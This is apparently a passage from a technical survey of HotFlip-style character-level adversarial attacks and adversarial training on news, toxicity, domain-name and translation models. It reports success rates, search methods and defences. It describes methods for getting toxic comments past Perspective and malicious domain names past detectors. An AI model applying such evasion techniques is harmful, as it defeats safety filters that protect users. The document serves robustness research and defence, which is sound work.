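|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | – |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 16.7 |
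| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip+, width 3, true scores for promising edits | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| Distilled attacker | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |

Greedy search did almost as well as beam search on 85% of the comments. The other 15% mostly consist of repeated profanities. Judging by the averages, greedy search needed about 80 flips on these, while a beam of width five needed about 18. Greedy search was also hardly faster overall, because each step took less time but it needed more steps. Doubling the beam width from five to ten doubled the time and saved only a tenth of a flip on average. Checking the true score of promising edits, as HotFlip+ does, helped more than widening the beam, but took almost three times as long as a beam of width ten.

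Word-level attacks without gradients show a similar pattern. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) attacked BERT, a subword language model, on Yelp reviews by swapping words for synonyms. In one of their three set-ups, greedy search succeeded on 63.2% of the reviews with 1,480 queries each, and beam search with a width of eight succeeded on 67.3% with 9,674. Beam search also changed slightly fewer words. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), widening the beam from 10 to 20 raised the success rate on a sample of 30 texts from 93% to 100%, a difference of two texts, and raised the number of queries per text from 531 to 1,334.

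### A network that imitates the search

The attacker in the last row of the table doesn't search. Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.15, and recorded every flip. Each flip became a training example for this attacker, with the text before the flip as input and the flip's position and new letter as the answer. Changing "sucks" to "xucks" and then to "xuxks" would give two examples.

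They then trained a recurrent network on these examples. Given a text, it outputs a probability for each position and, at each position, a probability for each of 96 characters. To attack a new comment, the network replaces the character at the most likely position with the most likely character there, and repeats this on the altered text until the classifier mislabels it. Each flip requires one forward pass of the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds, and no gradient.

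Training one model to copy the output of a slower procedure in this way is called distillation. The best distilled model learned from HotFlip+, the slowest and strongest search. It needed 5.05 flips on average, slightly more than HotFlip with beam search, but was 19 times faster than a beam of width five and 39 times faster than one of width ten. It also worked against Google's Perspective service, which rates how toxic a comment is and which the researchers could only query. After the attack, Perspective no longer rated 42% of 136 toxic comments as toxic.

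Gil and colleagues tested their fast attacker only on fixed models. During adversarial training the model changes with every batch, so an attacker network that has learned the weaknesses of an earlier version would gradually go out of date, and the slow search that produced its training examples would have to run again. One way to avoid this is to train the attacker alongside its target. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) does something like this for detectors of machine-written text, using a small network that scores which tokens matter most to choose where to attack.

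Another option is to predict the gradient from the model's internal state during the forward pass and skip the backward pass, as Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) do in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. In tests on language models, this produced 532% more successful attacks per unit of time, although each attack was less likely to succeed.

### Trainers and attackers have different budgets

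The inner adversary has to attack every training text again in each epoch, or pass through the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on 108,000 news items for up to 25 epochs, which requires up to 2.7 million attacks. With one-shot search, each attack takes one forward and one backward pass. With the beam search described above, each attack would take up to 300 of each, or up to 810 million of each over the whole training run. Yoo and colleagues likewise suggest that adversarial training with word-level attacks may call for a faster search, even if that search succeeds less often.

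Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-shot search when training both the classifier and the translation models. Ebrahimi reports that this made training only three to four times slower than usual.

An attacker has no such constraint, since they may need only one successful misspelling of one text. Even a beam search on all 7,600 AG News test items, at up to 300 forward and backward passes per item, would take at most about 2.3 million passes, fewer than the trainer uses for one-shot attacks alone. In the classifier experiments, the model was trained on flips chosen from a single gradient and then tested against an attacker who recomputed the gradient after every flip.

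## Training classifiers on gradient-selected flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a CharCNN-LSTM, the same kind of network that had misclassified the Soweto item. It feeds character convolutions (the CNN) into a recurrent long short-term memory network (the LSTM) with two layers of 500 units. They trained it on 108,000 of the 120,000 AG News training texts and kept the other 12,000 as a development set for choosing settings.

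### One training step

The training loop goes through the texts in batches of 64, so an epoch takes about 1,690 steps. Each step works like this:

1. Take the next 64 texts and their labels.
2. Run the model forward to get the loss, then backward to get the slope for every character slot.
3. In each text, score every possible flip, sort the scores, and apply the top $r$ flips at once, where $r$ is 20% of the text's characters.
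4. Add the 64 edited texts to the batch with their original labels.
5. Run the model on the enlarged batch and update its parameters to lower the loss.

If every text in the enlarged batch counts equally, step 5 lowers this average:

$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\big[J(\theta,x_i,y_i)+J(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\big]$$

Here $x'_i$ is the text $x_i$ plus the vectors of its $r$ chosen flips. The min-max objective includes only the worst permitted version of each text. This method uses a quickly computed estimate of that version and also trains on the original text, which helps the model stay accurate on normal spelling.

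Step 2 processes 64 texts and step 5 processes 128, so a training iteration takes about three times the computation of an ordinary one, plus the sorting. This fits the three- to fourfold slowdown that Ebrahimi reports, though an earlier version of the HotFlip paper reported four- to fivefold.

For the 98-character Soweto item, $r$ is 19, so training makes 19 flips. The item has only 16 words, so at least three flips must go into words that already have one. The test attacker may make at most nine flips in this item, and no more than one per word. The model therefore trains on texts with more flips than those in the test, but the flips are less well chosen.

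The inner adversary's edited texts all go into the training batch, including those the model still classifies correctly and those that have become unreadable. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the edits can make a text incoherent or change its meaning, and they limit the number of flips to reduce this risk.

They chose 20% based on development-set accuracy, presumably measured on unaltered texts, so another value might have made the model harder to attack.

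### Results on AG News

Ebrahimi and colleagues then attacked the trained models with beam search, using flips only. For comparison, they trained one model on random flips, which could replace a character with any character in the alphabet. They trained another with a method adapted from Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), which adds gradient-guided noise to the embeddings without changing any letters. An earlier version of the paper also tested dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training.

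| Training method | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Dropout | 7.81% | 93.59% | 5.9% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Noise on character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

The last column is the clean accuracy times the share of attacks that fail:

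$$\text{ordinary: } (1-0.0827)\times(1-0.9816) = 0.9173\times 0.0184 \approx 0.017$$

$$\text{HotFlip: } (1-0.0765)\times(1-0.6932) = 0.9235\times 0.3068 \approx 0.283$$

Of the 7,600 test items, the ordinary model classifies about 6,970 correctly before the attack and 130 after it. The HotFlip-trained model classifies about 7,020 correctly before and 2,150 after. Under attack, the trained model gets roughly 2,000 more items right than the ordinary one, but the attacker still turns almost 4,900 of its correct answers into errors.

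The success rate understates the gain, because an attack that needs nine flips counts the same as one that needs two. Ebrahimi plotted the average number of flips against text length and found that the attacker had to make more flips to fool the HotFlip-trained model.

The improvement on clean texts is much less certain. The drop in error from 8.27% to 7.65% amounts to 47 items, and the paper reports only one figure per method, with no spread across training runs. With 7,600 test items, each error rate has a standard error of about 0.3 points from chance alone. It is safer to conclude that the training didn't hurt clean accuracy, which matters because more robust models are often less accurate on normal inputs.

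### Why real flips may beat embedding noise

Training on random flips did little for robustness, and Ebrahimi calls it "very ineffective" compared with training on HotFlip's flips. This is probably because random flips fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time in the earlier test, so a model trained on them mostly sees misspellings it can already handle.

Embedding noise does follow the gradient. Let $s$ be the embeddings of the text, in sequence, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Miyato and colleagues add

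$$r_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

to $s$. This is a step of fixed length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They also rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because the model could otherwise make the noise negligible by growing its embeddings. Their method works on words. Ebrahimi adapted it to characters by tying the size of the noise on each character to the overall size of the embeddings in its word.

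The toy word "tea" from earlier shows how the noise differs from a flip. The embedding of "a" is (1, 0), and the gradient at that letter is (−0.5, 0.6), with length 0.78. A step of length 0.5 on this letter alone moves the embedding to about (0.68, 0.38), which matches no letter and is still closest to "a". The estimated rise in loss is 0.39, compared with 1.1 for the flip to "e", whose embedding is (0, 1). Training on the noise teaches the model to handle small shifts in the embedding of "a", but the attacker replaces the letter with "e".

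Miyato and colleagues wrote that their training was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since the altered embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They proposed it as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

Training with gradient-based noise gave 11.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.0% for random flips, even though only the random flips produced real strings. Following the gradient and using real characters both seem to matter, and HotFlip training does both. The comparison can't cleanly separate the two effects because the methods also differ in how much they change each text.

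### Why most attacks still succeed

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining 69.32% mainly to beam search, which can find combinations of flips that the one-shot training never included. They add that the same thing happens in computer vision, where the strongest attacks are too slow to use in training but break models trained against weaker ones.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because none of the models trained against a stronger search. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) comes closer, using AG News and a character-level convolutional network that follows the design of Zhang and colleagues. Its inner adversary assigns each position a probability for every character. It adjusts these probabilities over many gradient steps to raise the expected loss, with a penalty for changing too many characters,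 then samples edited texts from them.

On an ordinary model, this attack is much stronger than a greedy search that uses the gradient only to choose the positions. With up to five flips, it succeeded on 90.2% of the texts, compared with 72.3% for the greedy search, but took about 20 times as long. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier with this attack, and it was about 10% more robust than one trained on HotFlip's flips. It was more robust under all six attacks they tried, including HotFlip.

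The result supports Ebrahimi and colleagues' explanation, but Xu and colleagues were testing their own method against HotFlip as a baseline. Their training also draws several edited texts from each original, so the search may not fully explain the result. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) also compares its own method, Augmented Abstract Training, with HotFlip training on a character-level AG News model.

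### Limits of the AG News experiment

The 28.3% is only an upper limit, because a better search might also break some of the 2,150 surviving items.

A model that trains against a gradient attack can end up with less informative gradients, which weakens the attack without making the model much safer. This is called gradient masking, and several defences for image classifiers have failed because of it. One check is to attack the trained model with a method that doesn't use its gradients, but Ebrahimi and colleagues report no such test for the HotFlip-trained classifier.

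The experiment used only flips in both training and testing, so it doesn't show whether training on flips protects against insertions and deletions, which fooled the ordinary model on about four in five short texts. The only task was sorting news by topic.

The experiment also used only one architecture, and a transfer test suggests that this matters. Ebrahimi took texts with flips that had fooled the CharCNN-LSTM and fed them to a convolutional network like that of Zhang and colleagues. The second network's error rose from 9.07% to 12.20%, while the same number of random flips raised it to 9.63%. The two networks evidently have different weaknesses, so the training may benefit them differently. An attacker who has to use a substitute model would probably succeed far less often than the 69.32% success rate suggests, at least if the substitute has a different design.

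### Domain names, where the same training did much less

Infected computers in a botnet often find their controller by trying a long list of algorithmically generated domain names, which some classifiers read character by character and flag. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, attacked such a classifier with 32 white-box methods, including HotFlip. Because nobody reads the names, the attacker can change as many characters as needed without preserving meaning. One HotFlip flip got 94.04% of the malicious names past the classifier, and two flips got 99.48% past.

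Drichel and colleagues then trained the classifier on altered names from all 32 methods. HotFlip supplied about a seventh of these names, with a random number of flips from one to ten. After this training, HotFlip still got 99% of names past the classifier. Alternating between altered names and embedding noise during training lowered the rate to 96%, but it returned to 99% when they left out HotFlip's names.

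This gain is much smaller than on AG News, where the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%. Several differences could explain this. The attacker had no fixed budget, the names are short, and HotFlip's examples made up only a small part of the training.

Drichel and colleagues also found that training on embedding noise often protected better than training on real strings, which seems to contradict the AG News result. The two findings fit together better if we look at how each attack works:

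| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on real strings | Trained on embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on embeddings, rounded to the nearest characters | 80% | 61% | 31% |
| Direct character swaps (MaskDGA) | 99% | 66% | 98% |

Each figure is the share of malicious names that got past the classifier. The first row is one of 30 combinations of noise method and rounding rule, and not all of them follow this pattern. Training on embedding noise mostly helped against attacks that begin with embedding noise, while training on real strings helped against the attack that swaps characters directly. The AG News test used a character-swapping attack, so it favoured HotFlip training.

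Adversarial training fixed some crude weaknesses. The original classifier had learned to associate hyphens with harmless names, so malicious names with about half their characters replaced by hyphens evaded it 99.9% of the time. After the combined training, which didn't include this attack, they evaded it 40.0% of the time. The training also improved detection of unaltered names.

Drichel and colleagues cite a similar result for a malware classifier that reads a program's raw bytes. Lucas and colleagues made the classifier significantly more robust by training it on several attacks.

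### Training on HotFlip examples can backfire

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) reports that a sentiment classifier trained on HotFlip examples became easier to attack than the original. The paper suggests this happened because the examples were low quality and mainly added noise.

The training procedure may have contributed. The researchers apparently generated the examples against a fixed classifier and then added them to the training data, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues attack the current model at every step. A model trained on a fixed set of examples can learn to resist them while developing new weaknesses.

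### Work since 2025

Recent work has mostly moved from character-level classifiers to language models, and from deliberate attacks to everyday typos. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) still lists adversarial training with a loss-aware objective as one way to make a model resistant to misspellings.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, apply the idea to large language models, training only a small share of the parameters. One variant of their method, SDBN-h, lists character-level edits of each sentence, then uses the gradient to choose the one that should raise the loss most. Listing the edits first suits subword models, which have no gradients for individual letters. Cohen and colleagues report substantial gains on misspelled text, especially when training data is scarce. They describe HotFlip as an attack tool, although Ebrahimi and colleagues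 had already used it for training.

Models that read bytes are now often tested on random noise. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a language model that combines byte-level and word-level processing. Its developers tested it on prompts with 10% of the characters in each word scrambled, randomized or deleted, and on prompts written entirely in capitals. The model lost less accuracy than a comparable subword model, which lost three times as much on the all-capitals prompts.

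This is good evidence about typing errors, but it says little about deliberate attacks.

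## Training translation models on gradient-selected edits

In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The translation system had mistaken the Arabic word for another that differs by one character. Ebrahimi and colleagues begin their 2018 translation paper with this mistake, then examine how much damage an attacker could do deliberately and how far training can limit it.

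The character-level models learned to translate TED talks into English from French (235,000 sentence pairs), German (210,000) and Czech (122,000), with about 1,100 test sentences per language. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, has the same design as the news classifier, with filters over the characters of each word and a recurrent network on top. The decoder writes the English sentence one whole word at a time.

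### The loss of a whole sentence

A classifier's loss has a single term, for the correct label. A translation model's loss has one term for each word of the correct translation:

$$J(x, y) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A flip's score is still the slope for the new character minus the slope for the old one, but each slope is now the sum of the effects on all the output words. An attacker can keep only some terms of that sum to choose which part of the translation to damage.

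A translation model's decoder can take the most likely word at each step (greedy decoding) or keep several partial translations and return the best one at the end (beam search). Ebrahimi and colleagues computed gradients with greedy decoding, because an ordinary backward pass can't differentiate through the choices made in beam search, but they tested their trained models with a beam of width four. The attacker therefore targeted a slightly different decoder from the one tested, which probably weakened the attack a little.

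### Breaking, muting and replacing

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack. An untargeted attack raises the total loss. A controlled attack is meant to remove one word from the translation, so it maximizes only that word's loss, $J(x, y_t)$. A targeted attack is meant to replace that word with a chosen word $t'$, so it maximizes $-J(x, y_{t'})$, which makes the new word more likely.

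Here is an example with invented numbers. The correct translation is "good morning everyone", and the attacker is considering two flips in the source sentence:

| Source text | Probability of "good" | Probability of "morning" | Probability of "everyone" | Total loss | Loss on "morning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Flip A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.14 | 0.92 |
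| Flip B | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3.58 | 3.00 |

An untargeted attacker prefers flip A, while one who wants to mute "morning" prefers flip B, which leaves the rest of the sentence almost intact.

Muting a word is easy if the attacker doesn't mind turning the whole translation into gibberish, so the success measure has to penalize that. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the attacked translation $T_{adv}$ with a perfect result $T_p$, which is the original translation $T$ with only the target word changed. The attack succeeds if

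$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

where a higher threshold $\alpha$ demands a cleaner attack. In one German sentence, changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" turned "feminist" into "ruin" and altered nothing else, so the ratio was 1.00. In another, "öberdammt" for "verdammt" removed a swear word but garbled the end of the sentence, and the ratio was 0.52.

Targeted attacks are much harder than controlled ones, because the decoder chooses among tens of thousands of words. Ebrahimi and colleagues made the task easier by targeting the model's second most likely word. When they targeted the 100th most likely word, the success rate fell by a factor of more than ten. One targeted attack replaced "competition" with "throwaway", but only by turning "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which a human translator couldn't read either. The attacker could change up to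 20% of the characters in the sentence, and the rule against producing real words doesn't prevent most of those changes from being made to one word.

### When the gradient helps the attacker

If the aim is only to lower the BLEU score, the gradient hardly matters. Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word of the test sentences once, with either the gradient or chance choosing the edit. Each cell gives the resulting BLEU score for gradient-chosen edits first and random edits second:

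| Type of edit | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

The models' BLEU scores on clean text are between 26 and 38, so any of these attacks ruins the translation. Random swaps worked slightly better than gradient-chosen ones in German and Czech. BLEU counts matching words and runs of words, so once most of the output is wrong, further errors barely lower the score. The gradient helped most with flips, because the attacker has dozens of letters to choose from at each position and a random choice is rarely the best.

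Muting a word is different. A random edit usually lands in a part of the sentence that has nothing to do with the target word, while the gradient of that word's loss points to the characters it depends on. In the controlled attack, which used greedy search, the difference was large:

| Source language | Characters changed, gradient | Characters changed, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
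|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The character counts include only attacks that removed the word, whatever they did to the rest of the sentence. This leaves out the random attacker's failures, which may make it look better than it is. The query counts include failures and are presumably totals for the whole test set, which would mean about two queries per French sentence for the gradient-based attacker and eight for the random one. The gradient-based attacker was no faster overall, because it also had to run backward passes and sort the scores.

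Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks on such a brittle system are a poor way to compare attackers. The same reasoning applies to comparing defences, but their training experiments used only untargeted attacks.

### The training recipe

The training loop is the same as for the news classifier, except in how it chooses the edits. For every word, it draws a type of edit (flip, insertion, deletion or swap) and applies the edit of that type with the highest estimated loss. It edits all the words in parallel, and the original translations remain the correct answers for the edited sentences.

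Edit types are drawn in the same proportions as in real misspellings, which Belinkov and Bisk had collected from Wikipedia edit histories and essays by language learners. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a few flips, insertions, deletions and swaps could produce 80% of the German errors, 70% of the French and 64% of the Czech. Swaps were the rarest type in all three languages.

Some researchers working on images had suggested training on adversarial examples alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their translation models also had to be trained on clean sentences, or BLEU scores on normal text fell.

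Training took about three times as long as usual. The French sentences average about 22 words, so an inner adversary that recomputed the gradient after every edit would need 22 forward and backward passes per sentence instead of one, and training would take roughly 24 times as long as usual. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021) report in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* that most gradient-based training for translation uses one-shot attacks for this reason.

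For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model on the same four types of edit, in the same proportions, but placed the edits at random. They also trained a single model that they called an "ensemble". Half of its altered sentences came from the gradient-based adversary, and the other half contained either natural misspellings or words with all their letters shuffled.

### BLEU after training

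The table gives the BLEU score on clean text and then on text with one gradient-chosen edit in every word. The second row is Belinkov and Bisk's best model, which trained on a mix of shuffled words, keyboard slips and natural misspellings.

| Training | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 / 5.36 | 31.81 / 5.50 | 26.44 / 5.93 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mix | 34.55 / 7.08 | 29.22 / 6.14 | 22.21 / 5.89 |
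| Random edits | 34.48 / 13.60 | 28.27 / 10.79 | 22.31 / 8.60 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 / 31.94 | 31.81 / 26.51 | 25.53 / 19.42 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 / 30.01 | 31.54 / 25.06 | 25.45 / 17.03 |

The French model trained on gradient-selected edits kept 86% of its clean score under attack, while the ordinary model kept 14%. The German model kept 83%, and the Czech model, which had the least training data, kept 76%. Clean scores barely changed in French and German and fell by about a point in Czech.

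The gap between training on gradient-chosen edits and training on random ones is probably smaller than it looks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model trained on one kind of random noise, they started from test sentences that already contained that noise. They did this to make the comparison fair, but it apparently means that the randomly trained model translated sentences that had been edited twice, while the gradient-trained model translated sentences edited once. Belinkov and Bisk trained on a noisy corpus that they generated once and used in place of the clean one. If the random-edit model was trained the same way, its training data included neither clean sentences nor new edits in each epoch, which could explain why it lost three points on clean French text.

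The results on other kinds of noise don't have the first of these problems. For French, they were:

| Training | Natural misspellings | Keyboard slips | Shuffled letters | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mix | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 |
| Random edits | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 |
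| Ensemble | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 |

The gradient-trained model handled random edits as well as the model trained on them, in all three languages. It also did better than that model on natural misspellings and keyboard slips, which neither had trained on. This supports the idea that training on harder edits carries over to easier ones.

The gains from training on gradient-selected edits didn't carry over to shuffled letters, as when "noise" becomes "iones". The gradient-trained model scored 7.78 on these, hardly better than the ordinary one. A single edit leaves most of a word's letters in order, so filters that detect short strings still work. Belinkov and Bisk found that, in models trained on shuffled words, the filters' weights were nearly the same at every position, so the filters mostly ignored the order of the letters. Training on single edits probably does little to produce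 such filters, however well the adversary chooses the edits.

The ensemble trained on shuffled words and scored 34.42 on them. It had the best average over the six kinds of test text in all three languages, which is why Ebrahimi and colleagues prefer it. It was one to two and a half points worse than the gradient-trained model under gradient-chosen edits, and also worse on keyboard slips, so covering more kinds of noise slightly lowered its scores on some of them.

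### The test used the training attack

All these figures under attack come from the one-shot attack used to train the gradient-trained model. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't attack the trained models with greedy or beam search, though they had used both against the untrained ones, and they didn't try to mute or replace words in a trained model's translations. The loss they report on adversarial examples fell from epoch to epoch, but those examples came from the same one-shot attack.

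The news classifier was also trained on one-shot flips, and beam search still fooled it on 69% of the texts it had classified correctly. So a translation model that keeps 86% of its BLEU score might lose far more to an attacker who recomputes the gradient.

The two tables also show that gradient-chosen edits did hardly more damage than random ones to the gradient-trained French model (31.94 against 32.72), which is another reason for caution. The model may have no serious weaknesses left within this perturbation set, or gradient masking may be hiding them. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing with a different or stronger attack.

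### Training on swapped letters inside words

Michel and colleagues used the same TED talks in 2019, but their model read whole words. Such a model sees any misspelling as an unknown word. The gradient therefore decided only which words to misspell, and chance decided which two neighbouring letters inside each word to swap. Each training sentence received three such misspellings, all chosen from one gradient, and training took less than twice as long as usual. The loss was a weighted mix of the clean sentence $x$ and the edited one $\hat{x}$:

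$$(1-\alpha)\,J(x, y) + \alpha\,J(\hat{x}, y)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the model sees only edited sentences. Michel and colleagues then attacked the models with three swaps per sentence, apparently chosen one after another. They measured the damage as the percentage fall in chrF, a score based on short strings of characters shared with the reference translation, because it agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. Each cell lists French, German and Czech:

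| Training | BLEU on clean text | Fall in chrF under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.28 / 28.61 / 22.89 | 23.60 / 24.94 / 24.11 |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 35.63 / 28.66 / 23.66 | 16.08 / 20.24 / 20.41 |
| Letter swaps, $\alpha = 1$ | 35.33 / 28.45 / 23.00 | 15.72 / 17.19 / 16.46 |
| Any replacement word, $\alpha = 1$ | 33.96 / 27.06 / 21.51 | 25.67 / 26.24 / 25.99 |

Training on swaps alone reduced the damage by about a third and left the clean scores almost unchanged. Training on replacements with any word in the vocabulary made the models slightly easier to attack with swaps and lowered their clean scores. Michel and colleagues attribute the lower clean scores to edits that change the meaning of the source sentence, which teach the model to produce a translation that is no longer correct.

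Ebrahimi and colleagues, in contrast, needed clean sentences in the training data. Michel and colleagues may have been able to leave them out because their adversary edited three words, while Ebrahimi and colleagues' adversary edited every word.

A reduction of a third is much smaller than the gains in the character-level experiment. The architectures and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the attack at test time was probably a little stronger than the one in training, which would make the reduction smaller.

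### Learned adversaries and stronger baselines

Later work on translation mostly replaced whole words or subwords and looked for attacks that needed less computation. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which needed no gradients from the translation model and no reference translations. The researchers used it to alter all 1.3 million training sentences of a Chinese-to-English model, then continued training the model on both the original and altered sentences. The model's BLEU score rose from 35.48 to 40.31 on attacked test sentences and fell from 44.06 to 43.60 on clean ones. The attacked test sentences again came from the same attacker that had altered the training data.

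These attacks also transferred well between architectures. Edits learned against a recurrent model lowered a Transformer's BLEU score from 44.06 to 33.14, a larger drop than edits learned against the Transformer itself caused. An attacker without access to a translation model might therefore be able to seriously degrade its translations with edits learned against a substitute model.

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant trained their adversary, a small language model, alongside the translation model. Training took 1.5 times as long as usual, against 3.5 times for an earlier gradient-based method as they reimplemented it. They also pointed out a gap in earlier comparisons. Adversarial training adds altered sentences to every batch, so a fair baseline should get a bigger batch or random substitutions too. They then put random character errors into English sentences and measured how closely the German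 translations matched those of the clean sentences, again using BLEU:

| Training | 32,000 subwords | 40,000 subwords |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| Ordinary, double batch | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Random substitutions | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| Learned adversary | 31.4 | 31.5 |

The learned adversary helped most, but random substitutions achieved two-fifths to four-fifths of its gain. None of these models had trained on character errors, so the test measures how well the training carries over to a new kind of noise.

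### Are newer translation models still fragile?

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, ask whether large models still need special training of this kind. They put typos into a growing share of the words and fitted a line to the fall in COMET, a learned quality score. The slope estimates how many points a model would lose if every word had a typo. For French to English, the results were:

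| Model | COMET on clean text | Loss with swapped letters | Loss with keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (one language pair) | 89.21 | 66.00 | 66.05 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 89.25 | 20.75 | 21.80 |
| Tower (language model) | 89.63 | 27.64 | 31.89 |
| GPT-3.5 (language model) | 89.45 | 5.85 | 8.63 |

The four models perform almost equally well on clean text, but the older design is far more fragile. None of the open models was trained with a technique meant to improve robustness. Size and multilingual data don't fully explain the difference, because M2M, a multilingual model about as large as one version of NLLB, degraded nearly as much as OPUS.

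Another option is to run the input through a spelling corrector before translation. Peters and Martins found that a neural corrector raised OPUS's score on English-to-French translation by more than 40 points when at least half the words had typos, but slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. At least for random typos, a corrector can help with less compute than retraining.

Typos still lower the quality of machine translation. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open language models on simulated typing errors based on the keyboards of 12 languages. In one comparison, a small Gemma model's translation score fell from 35.35 with one typo per ten words to 29.68 with seven. With random letter edits that ignored the keyboard, the score at the higher rate was 24.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic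 typos did less harm because the models' training data contained them. Translation from English was also more robust than translation into English, the direction Ebrahimi and colleagues studied.

Neither Peters and Martins nor Zhao and colleagues used gradients to choose the typos. They found that ordinary typing errors do less harm than they used to. But a model that handles random edits can still fail on gradient-chosen ones. The French model trained on random edits in 2018 scored 32.62 on random edits and 13.60 on gradient-chosen ones, though the second score probably reflects two rounds of edits.

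Work in 2026 has continued to use gradient-based attacks on translation, editing words and subwords to build harder benchmarks. Kalikman and colleagues follow the gradient of a model that predicts how hard a text is to translate, so they need no access to the translation model. Their edited texts lowered an automatic quality score from 0.93 to 0.82 on average, and Gemini-3-Flash's score fell as much as the average model's. However, the edits don't preserve meaning. For example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became one about an odd old man insulting Marta at the market. Human raters also scored the edited texts lower for grammaticality, at 2.4 on a five-point scale against 4.0 for the originals.

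In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) replaced the gradient search with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite English sentences. The rewrites lowered the average COMET score from 0.63 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals. A spelling corrector would not help against such fluent sentences, and training on character edits probably would not either.

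## How trained classifiers fare when every edit is tried

The translation models faced the same attack in testing as in training, and the news classifier of Ebrahimi and colleagues faced a stronger version of it. A text that survives either attack may be safe, or the attack may have missed an edit that would fool the model. If the perturbation set is small enough, a tester can check by running the model on every text in it. Huang and colleagues did this in 2019 with classifiers trained on HotFlip's edits, and found that on film reviews HotFlip had missed many edits that fooled the classifier.

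### Listing every edit

A text counts as safe only if the model labels the original and every edited version the rules allow correctly.

Exhaustive accuracy is the share of test texts that are safe. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, define the same quantity as an average of minima. For $N$ test texts and a model $f$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x_i)}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

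The bracket equals 1 when the model is right on the variant $x'$ and 0 when it is wrong, so the term is 0 if the model misclassifies any variant. Accuracy under HotFlip replaces the minimum with the result for the variant HotFlip selects.

Trying every edit uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the results. The tester can stop checking a text at the first edit that causes an error, which makes fragile models quick to test, but confirming that a text is safe requires trying them all.

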